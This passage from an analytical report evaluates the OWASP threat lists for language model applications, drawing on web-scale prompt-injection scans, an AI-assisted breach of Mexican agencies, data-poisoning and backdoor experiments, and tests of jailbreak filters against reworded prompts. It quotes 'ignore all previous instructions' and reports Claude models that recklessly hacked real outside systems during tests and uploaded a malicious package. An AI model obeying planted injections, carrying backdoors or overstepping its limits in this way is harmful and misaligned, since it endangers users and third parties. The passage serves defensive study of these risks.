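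The researchers also tested whether models would follow the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models given plain text. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway. Plain text omits the hidden headers and comments that contain many of the injections, so some probably never reached the models, and the rate for those that did may be higher. None of the models had tools, and the sample was mostly pranks and traps for scrapers, so the result doesn't show how an agent would fare against an attacker who had tuned the wording to one product.

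### Three companies' findings

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages, for common prompt injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people then reviewed the results. They found harmless pranks, helpful notes for AI summarisers, search manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments.

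*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, draws on the security company's own monitoring of web traffic. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint, another security company, describes examples it found on live sites.

| Study | Where it looked | How it found injections | Prevalence | What they were for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
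| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses | 3,963 phrases, then manual checks | one page in 124,000 | mostly disruption and self-protection; 0.1% theft |
| Google | snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | phrases, then Gemini, then people | no figure | mostly pranks, guidance, search manipulation and deterrence |
| Unit 42 | its own monitoring, size not given | detections in that monitoring | no figure | 28.6% irrelevant output, 14.2% data destruction, 9.5% getting past AI moderators |
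| Forcepoint | live sites, number not given | four phrases | no figure | ten examples, including fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys |

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using these injections as weapons, while Google describes the attempts as unsophisticated. The two seem to be looking at similar pages and rating their severity differently. Unit 42 rates severity by what the text asks for, so it counts a hidden comment telling an AI system to "delete your database" as critical. Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to work. Google's assessment is more useful for judging present danger, because such a comment does nothing unless an agent obeys it and has a database it can delete.

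Unit 42 describes one case that looks like organised fraud. A page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments, contained 24 injections telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. The attacker hid them in many ways, including invisible text, encoded text and several languages, presumably hoping that at least one would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

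In other cases with a clear financial motive, one page promoted an imitation of a betting site, and others tried to make an agent donate, buy a subscription or send $5,000 through PayPal. Across these cases, the attackers wanted approval, visibility or payment. Researchers' best-known demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, steal private data instead. A developer who planned only for data theft might leave an automated reviewer or a payment tool exposed.

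Google also reports that malicious injections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and found that two thirds had already contained one a year earlier. This method misses sites that had removed their injections by October 2025, so it cannot confirm a trend. Adversa AI's *Top GenAI security resources* (2026) credits Microsoft with discovering "widespread recommendation poisoning" in February 2026 but gives no figure.

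These scans bear on OWASP's ranking because they provide some of the evidence about attempts that the incident records lacked. They give some support to the explanation that attackers seldom try, at least for stealing data through ordinary web pages. If defences were stopping most attacks instead, there would be many failed attempts, but the scans found few serious ones. The question remains open for email and for documents inside companies.

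OWASP's prompt injection entry covers nearly all 15,387 injections, but it puts a blogger's trap for scrapers in the same class as the fraudulent advertisement. A raw count of prompt injections on the web would therefore be almost useless for judging how much danger a company's assistant is in.

### OWASP's exploit round-ups

OWASP publishes its own collections of recent cases. The first-quarter 2026 edition covers 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP says it is not meant to be exhaustive. According to Claw Times, a small news site, that edition has eight incidents, each mapped to both the LLM list and the agentic list. The second-quarter edition has six selected cases.

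OWASP (2025) said it drew the cases in its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 from online sources and direct reports, and included research as well as documented exploits. The round-ups are not a sample of what attackers do, because they can list a conference demonstration alongside a theft.

They could still be a good test of the lists if some incidents could be recorded as fitting neither one. OWASP says the third-quarter edition "aligns each entry" to the two lists. When every case must be given a label, coverage is 100 percent whether or not the labels fit. The classifier behind the 2026 ranking apparently had the same defect.

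Some cases fit the listed categories well. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that misconfiguration and excess permissions mattered more in the first-quarter cases than ordinary software bugs. Excess permissions belong under excessive agency, a label that makes the remedy clear to a developer. The 2025 edition's jailbreak through a poisoned tool also fits easily under prompt injection or supply chain.

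A deepfake voice scam against banks, in the same 2025 edition, fits the threat list poorly because a cloned voice can fool a bank that has no language model application. Misinformation is perhaps the nearest entry, but it covers an application's own wrong answers, and improving those answers would not stop the caller. The breach of Mexican government systems, the first-quarter edition's most prominent case, has the same problem.

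According to Claw Times, the first-quarter edition used the 2025 LLM list and the third-quarter edition used the 2026 list. The sixth entry is excessive agency in the 2025 list but unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, so adding up codes over the year would mix two different risks.

### When the attacker uses the model

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used AI to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) gives figures based on records that investigators recovered from servers the attacker had controlled. The attacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI tools executed 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote exploits, mapped the agencies' networks and helped the attacker move further into them. The breach reached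 tax, civil registry, vehicle and patient records as well as electoral systems. SC Media puts the exposed data at about 150 GB and says the attacker also used ChatGPT.

No entry in the OWASP LLM list really covers this. If the attacker had to get Claude to ignore its safety rules, that step would be a jailbreak, which is similar to how OWASP first defined prompt injection. But that label would describe a problem with Anthropic's product, not with the agencies' systems. The nearest match was weaponised LLM abuse, a candidate that the working group left off the published list. The agentic list doesn't help the agencies much either, because it is about securing agents that an organisation runs itself.

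Leaving this kind of misuse off the list was reasonable, because an application security list is for people who build applications, and the developer of an email assistant cannot stop an attacker from using Claude Code. The list has only ten places, so an entry for this misuse would displace a risk the developer can reduce. The agencies needed defences against an intruder, and those are much the same whether a person or a model types the commands, although a model may type them faster. ATT&CK, which now has an entry for the breach, is a better place to list this misuse.

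The few companies that sell general-purpose models and agents are an exception. A customer who uses their product to attack someone is a problem with their own application, and they can watch for it in ways nobody else can. Thirty-four sessions is a lot of activity for one attacker. These companies need guidance on monitoring accounts and refusing requests, but there are too few of them to justify including it in a list for all developers.

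If OWASP includes such a breach in a round-up and maps it to the lists, it should not leave readers thinking that following the lists would have prevented it.

### When there is no attacker

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

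Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer intended. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It was assessing its own models, though it did find fault with them.

These agents were asked to hack during tests, and they hacked the wrong targets, which were real outside systems. The agents were not customers' deployments, and no criminal had hijacked the models.

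The lists cover this incident much better than they cover the Mexican breach. An internet connection that the test did not need is excessive agency almost by definition, and removing it would have kept the models away from real systems. The agentic list also has an entry for rogue agents, which comes closer to describing what the models themselves did. Anyone who installed the malicious package would have experienced an ordinary supply chain attack, even though the uploader was a model under test.

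The argument for excluding such cases is that security deals with adversaries. A security team studies what an attacker could make the system do, while an agent's poor judgement is a matter for safety testing and for whoever trains the model, since an application developer cannot retrain Claude to take evidence more seriously. Counting accidents with attacks also makes incident totals harder to interpret, because a rise could mean more attackers or more error-prone agents.

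That is a good argument for recording the two separately, but not for dropping the entry on excessive agency. A limit on what an agent can reach works whether a harmful action originates in a stranger's email or in the model itself, and a developer often will not know in advance which to expect. The entry already covered the part of the problem that a developer can control.

### What the field data miss

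*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security* (November 2025) compared recorded AI incidents with research and found that misuse and unreliable outputs dominated the recorded harm, while researchers favoured novel attacks. Misinformation and weaponised abuse similarly ranked much higher in the OWASP incident corpus than in the vote.

Part of that gap is surely real, because researchers gain little by publishing another case of a chatbot giving a wrong answer, and criminals gain little from a technique being new. But people notice a fake video or a wrong answer, often because they are its audience, whereas a thief who gets an assistant to leak a file wants nobody to notice. Records would therefore lean towards misuse and unreliable outputs even if quiet thefts were fairly common.

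The web scans also have gaps. None of them covers email, which is how EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. For example, Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate, on 23 hosts. But applicants normally send their CVs to the employer, so a crawl of public pages would miss nearly all the instructions hidden in them.

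Searching for well-known phrases probably also catches pranksters more easily than competent thieves. A prankster can copy "ignore all previous instructions" from a joke, but someone trying to get past a filter has good reason to use different wording. An attacker can also show the injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler. The 13 attempts at theft are therefore a minimum, and the scans provide no good way to estimate how many others they missed.

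A scan from the end of 2026 might look quite different from Google's comparison, which ends in February of that year. Google expected attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents became more capable and attackers automated their work.

Even a perfect scan would count only attempts. An agent's operator could check whether it obeyed, and what it then did, in the logs, if the operator kept any. A company that finds a leak may have to tell regulators or customers that data was taken, but it has little reason to publish the prompt that caused the leak. The Mexican case is well documented because investigators obtained the attacker's records. Without them, the agencies might have known about the break-in but never learned that a model had run more than 5,000 of the commands.

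## Data poisoning in experiments, rankings and recorded cases

Researchers can count prompt injections by scanning public web pages, but nobody has a comparable count for data poisoning in its original sense, tampering with training data. OWASP has still ranked data poisoning in the top five in all three editions of its LLM list. Experiments provide good evidence that the attack is cheap and hard to spot, but most recorded cases labelled as poisoning are actually supply chain attacks or prompt injections.

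### Getting bad data into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get that access. Many large collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, because the images take up too much space or belong to someone else. Anyone who trains a model from such a list downloads whatever is at each address at the time. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, a stranger can buy it and put a different image at the same address.

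At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. To check that people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that appeared in ten of them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but the researchers returned only error messages. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent of the set), and the resulting model mislabelled the targeted picture 60 percent of the time.

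Their attack on Wikipedia matters more for language models, which learn from text. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, and its software saves them in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before the software saves it. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the saved copy.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison these datasets. They found one suspicious domain in one dataset, belonging to a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so this is mild evidence that criminals were not interested. The search covered only image lists, not edits to Wikipedia or text posted on ordinary websites.

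### 250 documents

Cheap access to training data helps an attacker only if a small amount of poisoned data is enough. Earlier experiments had measured that amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. At a rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker would need about 155,000 long documents to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got proportionally more ordinary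 text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish.

The researchers tested the attack by giving each model the trigger and measuring the perplexity of its output, which is low for natural text and high for nonsense. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

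The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in two further tests. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and mostly a nuisance, and a more useful attack might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues put the poison into the data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could. They also did not put the poisoned models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant across a twentyfold range of data,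 which is a good reason to worry about larger models, but applying the result to them is still an extrapolation.

### Can the poison get in, and does it last?

Two of the missing steps have since had experiments of their own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a random web page ends up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages for comment sections and simulated the rest, so that they never had to post anything:

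**chance of inclusion = 3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%**

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Software could post that many comments, but the estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It treats every page with a comment section as open, although some sites require an account and many delete spam. The test comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text.

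*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result on persistence. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the text their models first learned from, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One version of the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of test requests with such a path. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant.

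Counting the best of 32 tries favors the attacker. An attack that the agent obeys once in 30 tries would count as a success about two times in three. But the measure is sensible for a popular product, where many users may encounter the trigger and give the attacker many chances.

The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a developer's usual checks would have missed the problem.

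Hu and colleagues' 0.1 percent poisoning rate comes to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. At their lowest rate, which used about as much poisoned text as the 250 documents, the largest agent still sometimes obeyed the trigger. They gave all three model sizes the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for this kind of backdoor.

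Other planted behaviour was less durable. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. In the agent experiment, by contrast, larger models were more likely to obey the trigger.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled it. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor, which involved running commands, survived. This is probably because the pairs were about harmful requests, so they trained the model directly against the first backdoor but had little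 to do with the second.

If that is right, developers cannot count on general safety training to remove a backdoor they don't know about. They would need to guess roughly what it does.

### How the entry grew while its rank fell

Practitioners feared poisoning before applications built on language models were common. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning -- Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Poisoning got ten votes and model theft, in second place, got six. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

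Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, suggested that people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One financial company named Tay as the kind of attack it worried about. Few respondents had much other knowledge to draw on, since only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with ordinary phishing and malware. The question also concerned the size of the effect, so respondents who chose poisoning did not necessarily expect it to happen.

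OWASP's first LLM list ranked poisoning third. Poisoning has dropped one place in each edition since, while its entry has expanded to cover more kinds of attack.

| Edition | Name | Rank | What the entry covered |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2023 | Training Data Poisoning | 3 | data for initial training, fine-tuning and embeddings |
| 2025 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | also shared model files that carry malware, and backdoors that stay hidden until a trigger appears |
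| 2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | 5 | also data that an application retrieves or reuses, and fine-tuning that undermines a model's safety training |

The first edition covered more than the 2025 change of name suggests. The summary in OWASP (2023) mentions web archives and books as sources of training data, but the full entry, OWASP's *LLM03*, already included fine-tuning and embeddings. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* added the risk of malware hidden in model files. Some file formats can run code as soon as someone loads the model, so an attacker can put ordinary malware in the file without changing what the model has learned.

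That addition made the entry overlap with OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, which also covers tampering with third-party models and data. A company that downloads a doctored model could use either entry.

In 2025 OWASP recommended keeping information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, because a developer can then correct the information without retraining the model. This is good advice, but it moves the risk to the database, which the expanded 2026 entry also covers.

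### Why the incident records could not place it

Steve Wilson said in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition that the project had tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. The project did not do this for poisoning, one of the three risks ranked by the vote alone.

Lambros and Wilson call these risks "frame-blind" because nearly all the records for each one were of a single kind, either vulnerability reports or news of AI harms. They therefore could not compare the two kinds to estimate how many cases their classifier had missed. The cut-off for this label looks somewhat arbitrary, because for at least 13 of the other risks they also had no measured miss rate in the harm records and used an assumption instead.

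Data poisoning fits poorly in both product flaw databases and news reports. Poisoned text may sit in a public archive that many developers use, rather than in a single product. Journalists need visible harm to report, and a backdoor causes none until someone uses the trigger. The classifier also confused poisoning with vector and embedding weaknesses, so some poisoning cases may have been counted there instead.

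The rule for merging entries may have raised data poisoning's rank in the vote. When the working group merged a narrower candidate into an existing entry, the combined entry kept the better of the two ranks, so a merger could raise an entry's rank but not lower it. According to Invicti, the data poisoning entry absorbed the candidate about undermining safety through fine-tuning. Lambros and Wilson do not report whether this changed the entry's rank.

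### Sorting the recorded cases

Under a strict test, an attack counts as data poisoning only if the attacker changed data that then changed the model through training. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that training data usually exists only while developers are building a system, and lists two exceptions. One is data collected in use that a model keeps learning from, and an attack that changes the model through this data passes the test. The other is information that an application retrieves and adds to a prompt. Tampering with this information fails the test because the model stays the same.

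| Case | What the attacker changed | Who did it | Strict data poisoning? | Better heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | messages the chatbot learned from | Twitter users | yes | data poisoning |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | the model itself, then shared online | researchers | no | supply chain |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | code inside the model files | unknown uploaders | no | supply chain |
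| Morris II email worm, 2024 | messages in an assistant's searchable store | researchers | no | prompt injection |
| Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory | notes the assistant rereads | researchers | no | prompt injection |
| Web pages that promote a product or source to chatbots | text a chatbot may read | site owners and marketers | only if a model later trains on it | prompt injection, or search manipulation |

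Only Tay clearly passes, and it was released six years before ChatGPT. The first three cases are among the eleven references in OWASP's 2025 entry, and most of the others are research papers or explainers. Despite its name, PoisonGPT was made by editing the model directly, without using any training data. The researchers then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, to show that others might download it.

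Kiribuchi and colleagues would divide the cases differently, since they separate data poisoning from model poisoning and class unsafe model files as code injection. These separate categories are more useful to a defender than one broad heading, because a malware scanner might catch code hidden in a model file but would not detect a backdoor the model had learned from text.

The planted web pages are the hardest cases to classify. A chatbot that reads such a page during a search faces an injection or a biased source. But Common Crawl, the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections, also supplies much of the text that developers train models on, so the same sentence could be a prompt injection now and training data later. One site in their wider collection repeated a promotional instruction 541 times, more than twice the number in the 250-document study. That count doesn't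 show that the text would work as a backdoor, because the text was short and identical, and a developer's software might remove the copies. Nobody in either study tested what such text does to a model that trains on it.

### Early warning or habit?

The entry can be read as an early warning, because poisoning could be happening without leaving records. An attacker may plant the text long before a developer trains on it, and the poisoned model then passes ordinary tests. If someone notices strange behaviour, tracing it to a few hundred pages among billions would be very hard. OWASP was also right to list cross-site request forgery in 2007, before the data supported doing so.

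On the other hand, most criminals have easier options. A prompt injection can work the same day on a product the attacker has already tried, while a poisoner has to wait for a model and cannot know who will train on the text. The vote may also reflect poisoning's reputation. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that voters may anchor on the previous list, and poisoning has been near the top of such lists since Tay was almost the only example to cite. Research also keeps it prominent. Nicholas Carlini is an author of three of the five studies of poisoning above, and OWASP cited the attacks from the 2023 paper in both of its first two editions. Poisoning's slow fall from third to fifth could mean that voters are revising their views of it or merely that they rank newer worries higher.

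The lack of cases would be informative only if people could detect existing backdoors. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a backdoor and auditors examine 50 models. If their methods catch 90 percent of backdoors, they have less than a 1 percent chance of finding none. That chance rises to 78 percent if the methods catch only 5 percent, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the models had no backdoors.

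Developers could therefore start by planting harmless backdoors in test models and asking a separate team to find them. If the team usually succeeded, and the same methods then found nothing in many released models and training sets, that would strongly support the view that data poisoning stays on threat lists out of habit. The support would be stronger if experts who had not seen the earlier lists ranked strict data poisoning much lower when model files and retrieved data were separate choices.

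The strongest evidence for the early-warning reading would be a single working backdoor in a released model, traced to text that an outsider had planted, or a set of archived web pages that all paired the same trigger with the same unusual response. An experiment could also support this reading if a few hundred documents produced a harmful backdoor in a much larger model and the backdoor survived a commercial developer's full training.

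For now, the early-warning reading is better supported for companies that train models, because the experiments test attacks on the data those companies collect. Most readers of the LLM list build on a model that someone else trained and cannot inspect its training data. They can check where model files come from, control what enters their own fine-tuning data and searchable stores, and stop an agent from running scripts it downloads. Blocking downloaded scripts would stop the backdoor in the agent experiment even if nobody found the backdoor. However, a developer would be more likely to look for that measure under excessive agency than under poisoning.

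## How the lists perform as working tools

Companies turn threat lists into tests, checklists and contract terms. Checking off an entry is useful only if attacks of that type now fail, and recent experiments suggest that a checked entry often means much less than that. Very little evidence shows whether companies that adopt a list end up with fewer flaws.

### Crediting defences with categories

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested which defences deal with which entries on the OWASP LLM list. Maiorano built four small programs that imitate a chatbot's web interface. The first had no defences and revealed its secrets on request. The second had a filter that refused requests matching patterns from known jailbreaks. The third had no filter but capped the length of answers, permitted only one model and accepted at most five requests a second from one address. The fourth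 combined the filter and the limits, required a login to see the assistant's tools, and removed passwords and personal data from replies.

An automated scanner sent 17 attacks to each program, covering five of the ten categories in the 2025 edition. The table counts findings, which are responses that revealed a vulnerability. One attack could produce several findings because the scanner tried it at several addresses.

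| Category | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

Maiorano credits the filter with stopping prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the usage limits with stopping sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption. Excessive agency disappeared only when all the defences were in place. The login was probably responsible, since it was meant for that category, but Maiorano did not test it alone.

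The program with usage limits did not have the filter, although the totals make protection appear to build up from left to right. It had nothing that could recognise a jailbreak, yet the scanner found no successful ones because it sent requests so fast that it hit the limit and got errors for many of the rest. The limit also stopped the attempts to extract secrets before they revealed any. An attacker who waited between requests would have got further.

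Maiorano concludes from this that a company might later raise the limit for a heavy user and reopen a leak that nobody had noticed because of the limit.

### What happened when the wording changed

For a second test, Maiorano used 60 attack prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model reword each one in five ways while avoiding the original trigger words. This time the requests went out slowly enough to stay under the usage limit. These are the results for the refusal filter:

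| Category | Original prompts blocked | Reworded prompts blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |

Rewording the prompts clearly lowered the filter's performance, but moving to the larger set of prompts had already lowered it more. With the filter on, the first test produced no prompt injection findings, while in the second test the filter blocked only a fifth of the prompts in their original wording. Five of the six jailbreaks in the first test correspond by name to one of the filter's patterns, so that test mostly used attacks that the filter already had patterns for. Maiorano describes a clean result from such a filter as "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage".

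The size of the drop is uncertain. Four of 20 is a small sample, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand, so some may no longer have been attacks. A drop is easy to believe, though, because a filter that looks for particular words will miss attacks that use different ones.

Maiorano also concludes that usage limits resist rewording. The test could not show this, because the limits blocked no prompts, original or reworded, and rewording could not lower a block rate that was already zero. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a cap on the length of an answer works the same way however the attacker words the request.

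The result for a real model is even weaker. When Maiorano put Gemini behind the filter, the share of blocked prompts did not change, and Maiorano inferred that Gemini's own safety training had added nothing measurable. But apart from server errors, the test counted a response as a refusal only if it contained the filter's phrase "cannot help with that", so if Gemini refused in other words, the test recorded a successful attack.

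Small choices in testing can change a product's score greatly, so a seller could truthfully quote very different figures for the same product. In an earlier run without pauses, both programs with usage limits appeared to block at least 98 percent of the prompts. With a pause of 0.3 seconds between requests, the program with limits alone blocked none, and the fully defended one blocked 10 percent of the original prompts.

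### Why a ticked category is not a closed one

Each OWASP category covers a wide range of attacks, and a test samples only a few of them. The attacks in Maiorano's first test left large parts of their categories untouched:

| Category | What the test tried | An attack it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | six jailbreaks sent directly by the user | instructions hidden in an incoming email |
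| Sensitive information disclosure | three direct requests for secrets or personal data | a leak through an image address, as in EchoLeak |
| Excessive agency | whether a stranger could view the assistant's tools | a legitimate assistant with a tool it does not need |
| System prompt leakage | two requests to reveal or reconstruct the prompt | rebuilding it from many harmless-looking answers |
| Unbounded consumption | a very long answer, an expensive model and a burst of requests | steady, costly use just below the limit |

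An email assistant could pass all of these tests and still forward private messages on a stranger's orders. The test for excessive agency is especially narrow, because putting the list of tools behind a login does not stop an assistant from sending mail without asking its user.

Even for the attacks a test does cover, a few clean results prove little. If a defence stops all *n* attacks in a random sample, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

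**highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

This comes to 39 percent for six attacks and 26 percent for ten. Reducing it to 1 percent takes about 300 attacks. The formula also assumes that the attacks are a random sample of what attackers will try, but attackers choose whatever the defence misses.

Attackers can also keep trying. Leung and colleagues put the accuracy of prompt injection filters at about 95 percent on known patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

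Newer attacks will probably make this problem worse. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models delivered as cloud services, including 50 defences. It found that when outside researchers designed attacks against a particular defence, the attacks mostly succeeded if the defence relied on a model to distinguish instructions from data. It concludes that such defences "have a shelf life". A team that ticks off a threat because it has one of these defences therefore needs to set a date to check it again.

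Some entries cannot sensibly be tested with prompts. For *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote ten hostile prompts for each of the ten categories and asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each was safe. The best, a small model trained to moderate content, recognised 76 of the 100 prompts as unsafe. Another recognised every prompt injection but none of the attempts to extract a system prompt.

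These scores measure whether a model can label an attack, which is useful for judging a filter, but not whether the model would resist the attack. One model labelled all ten supply chain prompts unsafe, and Shahin and Alsmadi credit it with "remarkable resilience" to supply chain attacks. A company using this model could still install a doctored software library, because that attack does not require a prompt to the model. The benchmark also reports no results for harmless prompts, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would get full marks.

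Maiorano handled this better by leaving out the five categories that a scanner cannot test by sending requests to a chatbot. These include supply chain, which requires checking software and its origins, and data poisoning, which requires checking how developers collect and prepare data. A scanner described as testing all ten categories through the chat window probably does not really test half of them.

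### The same problem with ATT&CK

Security teams learned a similar lesson from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. Many teams display their defences as a heatmap, a grid with a green box for each technique they have a rule to detect and a red box for each one they don't. Feffer (2026) explains in *Beyond the Heatmap* why a green box can mean very little.

Her example is the scheduled task, a program that Windows runs at a set time. An intruder can create one with a command, with the scripting tool PowerShell, with a task definition file or by editing the Windows Registry directly. A rule that watches for the command may miss the Registry edit, although ATT&CK files both under the same technique. Feffer calls each distinct method an implementation and proposes counting them:

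**implementation coverage = implementations detected ÷ implementations known**

A team that detects two of eight known implementations has 25 percent coverage, but its heatmap may show the same green box as the heatmap of a team that detects all eight.

Feffer also asks how robust and how precise each detection is. A robust detection is hard for an attacker to avoid, and a precise one separates attacks from normal activity well. A rule that looks for one malicious filename is precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. A rule that flags every new scheduled task is harder to avoid but will produce many false alarms.

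The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE research centre where Feffer works, has applied these ideas in two case studies. One examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or good the coverage was. The other examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. High coverage of the group's techniques hid the fact that some ways of carrying them out went undetected, and that the detections had weaknesses in robustness and precision. This is a serious problem because the group is known for using tools already included in Windows, so its activity can look like an administrator's.

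Implementation coverage is much more informative than a green box, but it weights every method equally. Suppose attackers use two of the eight methods in 90 percent of intrusions. A team that detects only those two scores 25 percent but catches nine intrusions in ten, while a team that detects only the other six scores 75 percent and catches one in ten. The measure also leaves out methods that nobody has catalogued yet.

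Detection rules can also stop working after a team has marked a technique as covered. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research into 14,652 detections, which found that 47 percent needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. These figures don't show how many attacks got past the rules.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* studies detection rules from the vendors Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic and from the community project Sigma to find out whether products that detect the same behaviour claim to cover the same techniques. If they do not, buyers cannot reliably compare products by coverage percentage, because a vendor with 60 percent coverage may detect no more than one with 50 percent.

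Developers could apply Feffer's approach to prompt injection by listing the routes through which hostile text reaches their application, such as email, web pages, shared documents, tool descriptions and saved memory, and reporting how many they had tested. A buyer would learn far more from "three of five routes" than from a tick beside prompt injection. For each route, developers would also need to vary the wording of the attack and check what the application did, because a model can refuse in its reply and still call the tool.

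### Do the lists reduce flaws?

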